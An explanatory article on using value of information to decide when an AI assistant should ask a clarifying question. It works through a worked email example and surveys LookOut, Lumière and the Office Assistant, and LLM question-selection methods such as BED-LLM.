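# Value of information as a rule for when an AI assistant should ask

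## How the value of a question is calculated

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information measures how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing at once. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first appeared 1991) describes medical expert systems that recommend a test if and only if the value of its information exceeds its cost.

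Researchers now apply the same idea to AI assistants, programs built on language models that send messages, book travel or write code on request. Requests tend to be incomplete. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "book a flight to London", which omits the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. Even a very capable model cannot recover facts that only the user knows. At each turn, the assistant can act on its best guess and risk doing the wrong thing, or it can ask and take up some of the user's time. If it asks about everything, the user ends up doing much of the work.

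### Belief, utility and acting now

Suppose a user writes "Send the report to Sam" to an assistant that handles email. The address book has two Sams, Sam Lee and Sam Ortiz, and the report exists as both a PDF and a Word file. The user's intent, written θ, has four possible values, one for each pairing of person and format.

The assistant cannot observe θ, so it has a belief b(θ) that assigns a probability to each possible intent. Suppose that, based on past correspondence, the recipient is Lee with probability 0.7 and Ortiz with probability 0.3, and that nothing favours either format, so each has probability 0.5 whoever the recipient is. The two intents involving Lee then have probability 0.35 each, and the two involving Ortiz have probability 0.15 each.

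A utility U(θ, a) is a number for how good action a is when the true intent is θ. Let the right person and the right format be worth 1. The right person with the wrong format is worth 0.9, since Sam can probably open the file anyway, and a report that goes to the wrong Sam is worth 0. The expected utility of an action is its average utility, weighted by the belief, and V(b) is the expected utility of the best action available:

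$$\mathrm{EU}(a \mid b) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a), \qquad V(b) = \max_{a}\, \mathrm{EU}(a \mid b).$$

Sending Lee either the PDF or the Word file has expected utility 0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.665. Sending either file to Ortiz has expected utility 0.285. So V(b) = 0.665, and an assistant that acts without asking sends the report to Lee.

### What an answer adds

Now suppose the assistant could put a question q and hear an answer y before acting. The answer would change the belief from b to an updated belief b_y, and the best action under b_y might differ from the best action under b. The assistant does not know in advance which answer will come, so it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. The value of information (VoI) is the gain over acting now:

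$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) \;-\; V(b).$$

If the assistant asks "Which Sam?", it will know the right person and have only the format left to guess, which is worth 0.95. The VoI is 0.95 − 0.665 = 0.285. If it asks "PDF or Word?" instead, it will get the format right but still send the report to Lee, who is the wrong person three times in ten. That is worth 0.7, so the VoI is 0.7 − 0.665 = 0.035.

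A question that settled both points at once would bring the expected utility to 1. Its VoI, 0.335, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and no question or series of questions can be worth more. The assistant can therefore check the EVPI first. If the burden of answering a single question exceeds it, the assistant can decide not to ask without scoring any particular question.

Asking takes the user's time and effort, which c measures on the same scale as utility. The assistant asks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c if that difference is positive, and otherwise acts. After each answer, it repeats the calculation with its new belief. If c = 0.04, the format question is not worth asking at first, because its value is only 0.035. Once the assistant knows which Sam the user means, the format always matters. Without asking, the assistant would choose the wrong format half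 the time and lose 0.1 in utility, so the question is now worth 0.05 and the assistant asks it too.

VoI is usually credited to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's article *Information Value Theory* (1966), which measure slightly different things. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* associates Raiffa and Schlaifer with the increase in expected utility, which is the formula above, and Howard with the buying price, the most a decision-maker should pay for the answer. For a risk-averse person, the two measures can rank sources of information differently when the sources belong to separate decisions. They are guaranteed to agree only if utility increases linearly with money.

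Subtracting c relies on a similar assumption, which Heckerman and colleagues call the delta property: if every outcome of a gamble improves by a fixed amount, the sure sum that the decision-maker would accept in its place rises by the same amount. An assistant that scores tasks and questions in plain utility points satisfies this automatically. Choosing the points is harder in practice. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, let the user set c, and count the effort of reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong action.

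### Information in bits

There is an older way to score a question, which ignores what the assistant will do with the answer. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief in bits, and a fair yes-or-no uncertainty is one bit. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the expected fall in entropy from hearing its answer:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta), \qquad \mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_{y} p(y \mid q,b)\,H(b_y).$$

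Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built this measure from Claude Shannon's information theory by adding a prior, the probabilities held before the experiment. Choosing observations by such a measure is now the standard form of Bayesian experimental design. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, also write EIG the other way round, as the expected fall in uncertainty about the answer from learning the intent:

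$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,y}\big[\log_2 p(y \mid \theta, q) - \log_2 p(y \mid q, b)\big].$$

This form is often easier to work with. When the intent determines the answer, as it does for both questions about the report, the EIG is the entropy of the answer.

"Which Sam?" has two possible answers, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so its expected information gain (EIG) is 0.88 bits. "PDF or Word?" has two equally likely answers, so its EIG is 1 bit. An assistant using EIG would therefore ask about the format first, although the question about Sam has eight times the value of information (VoI). Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to EIG because it can favour questions whose answers are irrelevant to the task.

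The omission is deliberate, because Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach decisions. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) treats both measures as cases of one scheme, in which a reward function scores the belief that remains after the observations. The scheme gives EIG if the reward is negative entropy, and VoI if the reward is the expected utility of the best action. The two measures coincide for an assistant whose only task is to state a probability for each intent, and whose score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one, but they can differ for an assistant that has to send a report.

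A question can provide information and still have no value. Suppose the assistant could ask "Is this for Thursday's meeting?", and the answer is certain to be yes if the user means Ortiz but has a 3 in 7 chance of being yes if the user means Lee. A "no" (probability 0.4) rules Ortiz out. A "yes" (probability 0.6) makes Ortiz and Lee equally likely. The EIG is 0.28 bits. But Lee is at least as good a choice as Ortiz after either answer, so the assistant would send the report to Lee and the VoI is zero.

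### The same belief with higher stakes

Suppose instead that sending the report to the wrong person has utility −4, because it might contain salaries, and that the assistant can also do nothing, which has utility 0. The belief is the same as before. Sending the report to Lee now has expected utility 0.7 × 0.95 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.535, so doing nothing is the best immediate choice and V(b) = 0. Asking "Which Sam?" still leads to an expected utility of 0.95, so its VoI rises from 0.285 to 0.95.

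| Question | EIG (bits) | VoI, wrong person worth 0 | VoI, wrong person worth −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Sam? | 0.88 | 0.285 | 0.95 |
| PDF or Word? | 1.00 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Is this for Thursday's meeting? | 0.28 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Both person and format (EVPI) | 1.88 | 0.335 | 1.00 |

The EIG column is the same for both levels of stakes because EIG depends only on the belief and the likely answers. The VoI columns differ in every row. At high stakes, the format question loses its small value because the assistant would not risk sending the report in either format. The question about Thursday gains value because a "no" makes it safe to send the report.

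Suppose the penalty for asking a question is 0.5, which is high, perhaps because the user is in the middle of a presentation. With low stakes the assistant should send the report without asking (0.285 and the EVPI are both below 0.5). With high stakes it should ask. A common alternative is a confidence threshold, under which the assistant keeps asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed level. The model's confidence that Lee is the right Sam is 0.7 in both cases, so the assistant would ask both times if the threshold were above 0.7 and neither time otherwise. No single threshold gives both correct decisions. Dong and colleagues call such thresholds brittle because somebody has to tune them by hand for each task and each penalty. A threshold derived from the utilities avoids this problem because it changes with the stakes. Eric Horvitz designed LookOut, an email assistant, this way.

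### Why the value before costs is never negative

Someone who hears an answer can always ignore it and do what they had already planned, so a free answer cannot make their expected result worse. Philosophers call this Good's argument, after the statistician I. J. Good.

The formulas give the same result. Let p be the probability that the user means Lee, and take the high-stakes case. Sending the report to Lee is worth 4.95p − 4, sending it to Ortiz is worth 4.95(1 − p) − 4, and doing nothing is worth 0. V(b) is the largest of these three values at each p. As p goes from 0 to 1, V(b) falls from 0.95 to 0 at p ≈ 0.19, stays at 0 until p ≈ 0.81, and rises back to 0.95. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex, which means that its graph never goes above the straight line joining any two of its points.

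An answer moves the belief left or right along the curve. Under Bayes' rule, the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the original belief: for "Which Sam?", 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Because the curve is convex, its average height at the new beliefs is at least its height at the original belief, so the VoI is never negative. The VoI is zero when the original belief and all the new beliefs lie on the same straight stretch of the curve, as with the question about Thursday when stakes are low.

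Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply this argument to assistants, on the condition that the same candidate actions are available before and after the question. This condition can fail because a language model usually drafts a few candidate actions each time. If it drafted a good action before the question and only weaker ones after it, asking would look harmful.

Averaged over the possible answers, a question cannot lower the value of acting or raise the uncertainty, but a single answer can do both. If the user says yes to "Is this for Thursday's meeting?", the low-stakes value of acting falls from 0.665 to 0.475, and the uncertainty about the recipient rises from 0.88 bits to 1, because the assistant has learned that its 0.7 probability for Lee was too high.

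Asking is safe only by the assistant's own probabilities. Suppose one answer in five to "Which Sam?" is wrong, perhaps because users click the first name on the list, but the assistant treats every answer as certain. With high stakes it then gains 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.04 on average, slightly worse than doing nothing, although it had calculated a gain of 0.95. An assistant that allowed for the errors would send the report only if the answer was "Lee". It would do nothing if the answer was "Ortiz", because the probability of Ortiz would still be only 0.63. Its expected gain would be 0.29. *The Value of Knowledge* discusses a form of updating for such cases, credited to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an observation makes a proposition highly probable but not certain. EIG has the same weakness. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) distinguishes the subjectively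 expected gain from the actual gain, which can be negative even on average when the prior fits the data badly. Any rule of this kind therefore depends heavily on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true.

### Looking one question ahead

The VoI formula calculates a question's value as if the assistant had to act immediately after the answer. This simplification is called one-step lookahead, or myopic analysis in older work. Heckerman and colleagues point out that the procedure violates this assumption, because the system recalculates after each answer and may well ask another question.

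Valuing questions one at a time misses their value in combination. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) borrows two terms from economics to describe this, substitutes and complements. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is worth less after the other. The dew point and the temperature are complements. Rain is likely when the two are close together, so either number alone helps little.

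One-step lookahead can fail when questions are complements, meaning they are worth more together than separately. In the low-stakes case, suppose the user is passing on a colleague's request and does not know the surname, so asking "Which Sam?" is useless. The assistant can ask about Thursday's meeting or ask "Is it about the Hamburg office?" For each question, the answer is certain to be yes if the recipient is Ortiz and has a 3 in 7 chance of being yes if it is Lee. Each question alone has a VoI of zero, because one yes only makes the two Sams equally likely. Two yeses raise the probability of Ortiz to 0.7 and change the decision, so the pair is worth 0.163. Asking both is worthwhile even after subtracting 0.05 for each question, but an assistant that looks only one step ahead asks neither and sends the report to Lee. Krause and Guestrin prove that VoI lacks diminishing returns even in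 models as simple as this one. Their intuition is that a decision-maker may need several observations before being convinced to change course.

EIG does better on this example. It gives each indirect question 0.28 bits, so an assistant guided by EIG would ask one of them and then recognize the value of the other. When answers are independent of one another given the intent, as they are here, information gain does have diminishing returns. Picking the best question each time then gains at least about 63% of the information that the best set of the same size would. Outside that condition, EIG can stall too. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives a case of two observations that provide zero bits separately but resolve a one-bit uncertainty together. Similarly, seeing one of two hidden fair coins gives no information about whether they match, but seeing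 both settles it.

Planning whole sequences of questions would solve the problem, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of questions. Krause and Guestrin show that even evaluating the VoI of a set of observations is intractable in general for simple diagnostic models. Heckerman and colleagues propose an approximation that takes little computation. When no single test is worth its cost, they rank the tests by net value and calculate the value of the top two together, then the top three, and so on. How much one-step analysis loses depends on the task. They report an early study in which it did not noticeably harm a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. An assistant probably loses even less in most conversations, because it can usually ask directly for what it needs to know.

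The formula also assumes that the user can't correct the assistant after it acts. If the user can correct it, a wrong first attempt also provides information, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add the value of that information to the value of acting. This would strengthen the case for showing the user a draft without asking first, but not for emailing a report, because a correction can't undo delivery to the wrong person.

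### Explicit rules, learned policies and amortisation

An explicit rule outside the model's weights calculates the value of a question each time the assistant has to decide whether to ask. Dong and colleagues prompt a language model to state its belief as probabilities, predict how a user with each intent would answer, and restate the belief after each imagined answer. In the report example, with four intents and two questions that each have two possible answers, the model makes eight predictions and states four updated beliefs before the assistant sends anything. This is slow, but a person can inspect every number behind the decision, and if the user becomes busier, the developer only has to change c. The weakness is that the model's probabilities may be wrong. If the probability for Lee should have been 0.95 instead of 0.7, every product calculated from it is wrong too.

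A learned policy is a way of asking questions that a model acquires through training. Developers typically let the model practise on conversations, often with a second language model that plays a user with a hidden intent, and reward it when the task turns out well. In use, the model produces a question or an action without needing a list of intents or a table of utilities, and it may pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down. However, when it asks something odd, there is no explicit number to check. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that methods of this kind typically assume a fixed cost to the user, and Dong and colleagues note that the training tends to be specific to one task.

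Amortisation does the heavy computation during training, so that the model can reproduce the results in use with little compute. For the report, a trainer would calculate that "Which Sam?" is worth 0.285 and "PDF or Word?" 0.035, and reward the model accordingly across many such requests. Later the model asks about Sam without calculating anything. From outside it looks like a learned policy, since it states no belief when it asks, but it is trained on an explicit score for each question and not only on how the conversation ended. Another advantage, according to Kriz and colleagues, who amortise EIG, is that the probabilities used for scoring need not come from the model in training, so a weak model can learn from better estimates than its own. The model learns the stakes during training, however. If next month's report includes salaries and the value of sending it to the wrong person falls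 from 0 to −4, an explicit rule needs one new number, while an amortised model goes on asking as before unless its trainers made the stakes part of its input.

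## LookOut: an email assistant that asked by expected utility

LookOut was an experimental assistant for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Eric Horvitz described it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), where "mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something or look at their calendar. It then compared that probability with two thresholds, which Horvitz derived from utilities, to choose whether to do nothing, ask, or open the calendar without asking.

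### From an email to a probability

*Systems and methods for directing automated services for messaging and scheduling*, a patent by Horvitz and Jacobs on the same method, gives the example of a message from Bob that reads "How about lunch on Thursday?" The software creates a calendar entry, "Lunch with Bob", for noon on Thursday. Without the software, the user would have to open the calendar, find the right day, and type in the time and the subject.

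LookOut handled a message in two stages. The first only estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or check the calendar. It used a support vector machine, a classifier that learns from labelled examples how to separate two groups. The examples were about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar and half not. Horvitz and Jacobs suggest that developers also supply typical phrases, such as "let's meet", and features such as whether the message mentions a time.

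The second stage ran only if LookOut acted or the user agreed to its offer. It worked out the date and time from the text, counting from the day the sender wrote the message, so that "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It then filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it could not find a definite time, it showed the relevant day, week or month instead. A wrong guess then did less harm, because the user was still in roughly the right part of the calendar.

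LookOut could ask through an ordinary dialog box or through an animated character that spoke and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". How long the character waited for a reply depended on the probability that the user wanted help. If the user didn't respond, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### Deriving the two thresholds

The belief here is a single number, p, the probability that the user wants the service. Each of the three options has one utility if the user wants the service and another if they don't. Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the thresholds. In the illustrative numbers below, doing nothing has utility 0.

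| Option | User wants the service | User does not want it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9p − 0.1 |
| Act | 1 | −1 | 2p − 1 |

Asking is slightly worse than acting when the user wants the service, because they have to reply first, but much better when they don't, because a needless question is less of a nuisance than an unwanted calendar window.

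The three expected utilities are straight lines when plotted against p, and the best option is the one whose line is highest. The assistant does nothing when p is below about 0.11, where the expected utility of asking, 0.9p − 0.1, rises above zero. It asks from there up to p ≈ 0.82, where the expected utility of acting, 2p − 1, overtakes that of asking, and it acts above that. If it could not ask, it would act whenever p was above 0.5.

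Each threshold depends on only two quantities. Let g be what the assistant gains by choosing the bolder of two options if the user wants the service, and let l be what it loses by doing so if the user doesn't. The bolder option is better when pg > (1 − p)l, so the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{l}{l+g}.$$

Asking instead of doing nothing gains 0.8 if the user wants the action and loses 0.1 if not, so asking is better when the probability that the user wants it is above 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. Acting instead of asking gains 0.2 or loses 0.9, so acting is better above 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82.

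The value of information gives the same answer. Without asking, the assistant's best expected utility is 0 when p is below 0.5 and 2p − 1 when it is above. If it knew whether the user wanted the service, it would act only when they did, for an expected utility of p. The expected value of perfect information is therefore p below 0.5 and 1 − p above. Asking lowers utility by 0.2 if the user wants the service and 0.1 if they don't, or 0.1 + 0.1p on average. The value of the information exceeds this loss exactly when p is between 0.11 and 0.82.

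### How the thresholds move

Now suppose that an unwanted action has utility −4, perhaps because the assistant also sends a reply accepting the invitation. The loss from acting instead of asking when the action is unwanted rises from 0.9 to 3.9, and the upper threshold rises to 3.9/4.1 ≈ 0.95. The lower threshold stays at 0.11 because it depends only on the utilities of asking and doing nothing. At p = 0.9, the assistant now asks instead of acting.

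When an assistant is uncertain about only one yes-or-no question, an expected-utility rule is a threshold rule. Its thresholds change with the stakes, unlike the confidence thresholds that developers tune for language-model agents.

Horvitz gives several reasons why the utilities might change during a working day. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A large screen lowers the threshold because the window covers less of the user's work. If the user is in a hurry, failing to provide a service they want is worse. With the numbers above, lowering the utility of that outcome from 0 to −0.5 would reduce the threshold for asking from 0.11 to 0.07.

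In some situations, asking is never the best option. Suppose the user is giving a presentation, and a question is worth 0.4 if they want the service and −0.5 if they don't. Asking would beat doing nothing only above p = 0.56, and it would beat acting only below p = 0.45, so the assistant should act above p = 0.5 and do nothing below it. *CATWAY* (2026) derives the same pair of thresholds for robots that can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it, using calibrated confidence from a language model as the probability. In its derivation, asking is the best option for some probabilities only if the threshold between refusing and asking is lower than the one between asking and executing.

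A pair of thresholds is not enough when there are more than two possibilities. *CATWAY* also covers a case with four, one of which favours executing the command. With its costs, executing beats asking only if the probability of the favourable possibility is greater than a weighted sum of the probabilities of the other three, with weights of 5, 2 and 18. Suppose the robot gives the favourable possibility a probability of 0.9. If the remaining 0.1 belongs to the possibility with weight 2, the robot should execute the command, since 0.9 is more than 0.2. If the 0.1 belongs to the one with weight 18, the robot should ask, since 0.9 is less than 1.8. No threshold on confidence alone can give both answers, because the robot's confidence is 0.9 in both cases.

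Another limitation is that the formula can't make permission a strict requirement. Any finite loss gives an upper threshold below 1, so a sufficiently confident assistant will always act without asking. Even if an unwanted action had utility −100, the threshold would be about 0.998. Acting without asking is reasonable for a calendar entry that the user can delete. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that offer help unprompted, also weighs benefits against interruptions, questions, errors and lost privacy, but it requires authorisation however large the expected benefit. If the assistant does not know whether it has permission to do something outside the conversation, it may ask for permission but may not go ahead.

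### Where the numbers came from and what Horvitz tested

LookOut got its probabilities from data, but people set its utilities. Users could replace the default utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz does not explain how he chose the defaults. Horvitz and Jacobs use 0.4 and 0.7 as example thresholds, and suggest that a user who distrusts automatic scheduling might want a threshold for acting above 0.9 and later lower it to 0.7. Horvitz notes that a directly chosen threshold still implies a view about utilities. By the formula above, a threshold for acting of 0.9 means that the loss from an unwanted action is nine times the gain from a wanted one, both measured against asking. At 0.7 the ratio is about 2.3.

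The probabilities are more doubtful, because half of the training messages were relevant to a calendar and the proportion in a real inbox is probably much lower. If it is one in ten, a message that the classifier scores at 0.82, correctly for the balanced training set, would have a true probability of about a third, and LookOut would open the calendar when it should have asked. Horvitz does not mention correcting for this, although LookOut could adapt to its user by periodically retraining on new messages. It labelled a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar or scheduled something soon after reading it.

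Horvitz reports testing only the timing of LookOut's offers. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before they started the scheduling service themselves. They waited longer with longer messages, up to a point, in an S-shaped curve. LookOut's default model, based on these studies, delayed offers until the user had probably finished reading. Horvitz gives no figures for how often the classifier was right, how often users accepted an offer, or whether the calculated thresholds worked better than fixed ones, so the case for LookOut's rule rests on its derivation and not on measured benefits to users. Microsoft showed the system in a television commercial in 1998, and its page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut as an early exploration.

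The rule did have practical advantages. Once the two thresholds were set, LookOut only had to compare one probability with them to choose between the three options. Users could also check its judgement before trusting it. In manual mode, LookOut could display a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have stepped in, and users could hover over the icon to see what it would have done.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

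LookOut followed an earlier Microsoft project on guessing what software users need. That project began in 1993 and led to a prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, *The Lumière Project*, 2013; first appeared 1998).

The researchers first tested whether people could do the job. Volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks and were told that an experimental help system would sometimes offer advice. The advice came from human experts in another room, who could see only the volunteer's screen. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually uncertain. Their bad advice was harmful because volunteers took it seriously and started trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. With experience, they became more cautious about offering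 help.

The Excel prototype used a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another, that covered about 40 problems a user might have. It drew on evidence such as pauses, searches through several menus and undone commands to calculate the probability of each problem and, separately, the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. When the second probability passed a threshold the user had set, a small window offered help. The window had what the researchers called a "volume control" for moving the threshold, and it closed with an apology if the user ignored it. The prototype would not offer help again until the topics it rated most likely changed.

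Horvitz and colleagues also tried using approximate value of information to decide which unknown facts were worth finding out, including by asking users about their goals. They left this out of the Excel prototype, which only watched what users did and answered their queries. The prototype had a threshold for offering help, and LookOut added one for asking a question.

Microsoft released the Office Assistant, the animated helper whose default character became known as Clippy, with Office 97. It was derived from Lumière but left out much of the research. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it covered far more goals than Lumière, up to thousands in each program, but with shallower models. It kept no lasting profile of the user and looked at only a few recent actions. It also lacked the part that offered help based on probability or expected utility, and it showed the results of its Bayesian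 analysis only when the user asked for help. In 1997 Horvitz told Salon that the Assistant was "very much a first pass".

The unrequested tips came from a different system. In *Lumiere Project*, an account on his website, Horvitz writes that the Office team used a "relatively simple rule-based system" to make the character appear, and that his group had worried it would distract people.

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gives the product team's side in Hardcore Software's "042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown". He says the great mistake was having the Assistant offer to help write a letter when someone typed "Dear" and a name in a new document and pressed return. He objects to Horvitz's later explanation that Office had used too little of the research, and says the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions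 to make.

Clippy's unpopularity is poor evidence against using expected utility to decide when to interrupt, because the released product did not work that way. Sinofsky's objection is still serious when it comes to estimating the probabilities. The Excel prototype needed them for about 40 problems, and Office needed them for thousands.

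## BED-LLM: choosing the question expected to tell most

Lumière could consider only the problems that its developers had listed in advance, and Office had thousands. A language model can write such a list itself. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), named for Bayesian experimental design, uses a language model to choose questions. Before each question, the method lists what the user might have in mind, predicts how a user with each intent would answer several candidate questions, and asks the candidate with the highest expected information gain (EIG). It works with existing models and needs no further training.

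The main test is the game 20 Questions. One player thinks of something, such as an animal, and the other tries to identify it with at most 20 yes-or-no questions. Only finding the answer matters, so the game suits a measure that ignores what the information is for. EIG even does better here than the value of information (VoI) with one-step lookahead. Suppose 16 animals are equally likely and only a correct guess counts. An immediate guess is right 1 time in 16. After any yes-or-no question that separates the animals into two groups, a guess is right 2 times in 16, whether the groups are eight and eight or one and fifteen. "Is it a mammal?" and "Is it a moose?" therefore have the same one-step VoI. EIG gives an even split 1 bit and the moose question 0.34 bits, and four even splits are enough to identify the animal.

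### Three earlier methods

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of possibilities, such as diseases. A language model proposes several questions and, for each one, sorts the possibilities by whether the answer would be yes or no. A question's information gain is the entropy of this split, which is highest when the two groups are equal. The method then simulates each answer, proposes follow-up questions and scores those too, up to three steps ahead. It adds up the scores along each branch, averages over the branches, and asks the first question with the best average. This goes further than one-step lookahead, but it averages over all the simulated follow-up questions, whereas an assistant would ask only the best one. The paper reports that planning a single step also worked well.

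Across five datasets covering guessing games, medical diagnosis and troubleshooting, the success rate was on average 38.1% higher, in relative terms, than when the same models simply asked their own questions. On one dataset of common things, GPT-4's success rate rose from 50.5% to 71.2% when it had the full list of possible answers, and from 48.6% to 55.3% when it did not. The main limitation is that an answer can only rule out possibilities. Hu and colleagues point out that a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19, and suggest updating probabilities instead.

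*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, OPEN, that does update probabilities, but in a separate statistical model. OPEN learns which news articles a person would rather read. GPT-4 names ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and the statistical model holds a probability distribution over how much weight the person gives each one. OPEN calculates the EIG of every possible choice between two options with two features each, and GPT-4 turns the choice with the highest EIG into a readable question with two sample articles. OPEN then uses the person's answer to update the distribution by an approximation to Bayes' rule.

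OPEN is unusual in this literature because real people tested it, about 40 for each version. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's statistical model predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers. The model is rigid, though, because it treats a person's liking for an article as a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. GPT-4 found its own open-ended questions more useful than either kind of pairwise question, but OPEN cannot use answers to open-ended questions.

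Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025, *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*) sample possible solutions to a request, such as several programs that all fit an incomplete description. They then ask the question that divides the solutions most evenly, assuming that each solution has exactly one answer to each question. This is nearly true for code, because running a program on a test input shows what it does. After four such questions, the model's programs passed hidden tests more often than after four questions it had written without choosing them this way. The gap was smaller for more capable models. In a guessing game about animals, giving every sampled animal equal weight worked much better than using the model's own probabilities.

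### How BED-LLM chooses a question

BED-LLM keeps the sampling and the equal weights, but allows the answer to be uncertain even when the intent is known. Suppose the user is thinking of a famous person and has answered yes to "Born in the 20th century?" and "Is this person male?" BED-LLM chooses the third question as follows.

1. The model writes a list of people who fit the answers so far, aiming for at least 15. It writes them as a single list, with a prompt that calls for variety, because separate requests tend to return the same few names.
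2. For each person, the model goes back over the earlier questions and estimates the probability of the answer that the user actually gave. BED-LLM discards anyone for whom one of these probabilities is below 0.2. If too few people remain, it samples again, up to three rounds in all. In later turns, people who survived the previous turn stay on the list unless the latest answer rules them out. Everyone left has equal probability.
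3. The model reads the remaining names and proposes 15 questions that would divide them roughly in half.
4. For each question and each person, the model predicts the probability of each answer, and BED-LLM calculates the EIG of the question from these predictions.
5. BED-LLM asks the question with the highest EIG and adds the answer to the history.

If only one person is left on the list, BED-LLM guesses that person, which uses one of the 20 questions. Otherwise, with 15 people and 15 questions, the fourth step alone requires 225 predictions.

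The calculation in that step is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) \approx H\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid \theta_n, q)\right] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big[\,p(y \mid \theta_n, q)\,\big],$$

where θ₁ to θ_N are the people on the list and H is entropy. The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer, averaged over everyone on the list. The second is the average entropy of the answer for somebody who already knows which person it is. The difference is how much of the uncertainty about the answer comes from not knowing the person. This is the second of the two ways of writing EIG given earlier, with a small sample in place of the full belief.

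### Why the second entropy matters

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the formula with these questions about the famous man. The numbers are illustrative.

| Question | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average entropy once the person is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
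| Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about the 19th century is useless because the user has in effect already answered it. The questions about Europe and metal both have unpredictable answers, so a method that used only the first column would rate them almost equally. But the Europe question would narrow the list, since Hugh Laurie is clearly European and Barack Obama clearly isn't. Hardly anybody knows which kind of metal either man prefers, so learning that the answer is "thrash" would leave the list nearly unchanged.

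A method that assumes one fixed answer for each person can overrate a question like this. If the model must answer yes or no about the musical tastes of 15 people, its guesses may well split about evenly, and the question will look nearly perfect. The second entropy removes such questions and also lowers the score of vague ones, whose answers are hard to predict whoever the person is. It adds almost no computing because it uses the same 225 predictions as the first.

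In theory, BED-LLM could measure uncertainty about the person directly, by supposing each answer in turn and asking the model how likely each person would then be. A consistent probability model would give the same EIG either way. Language models aren't consistent, because choosing a person and then predicting the answer gives different joint probabilities from predicting the answer and then choosing a person. Choudhury and colleagues therefore recommend relying on the model's probabilities for whichever of the two is simpler. Here the answer is simpler, because it has only two likely values. When they asked a model 200 times for a famous person who fitted two earlier answers, a handful of names such as Vincent van Gogh made up most of the replies, so the spread of the replies was a poor measure of how many people fitted.

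### Why the model's own beliefs are not enough

The filter in the second step matters because models often list candidates that contradict the conversation, even with all of it in front of them. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the person was male and often associated with civil rights or social justice, yet its 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Choudhury and colleagues report that such contradictions, and premature confidence in a few candidates, became more common as the conversation grew longer. Kobalczyk and colleagues saw the same growth in contradictions with GPT-3.5 in their animal game.

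Choudhury and colleagues suggest two reasons. The answers to good questions cover very different things, so they are hard to combine. Also, much of the benefit of examples in a prompt may come from helping a model recognise a familiar task, which doesn't help it learn facts about a particular user.

Newer models may be better at this, but they still have difficulty. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 20 Questions, models whose questions had similar EIG still differed substantially in how often they identified the target. The researchers then gave several models the same finished conversations and asked each to identify the target. Stronger models did better, so some of the failures came from poor use of the answers rather than poor questions.

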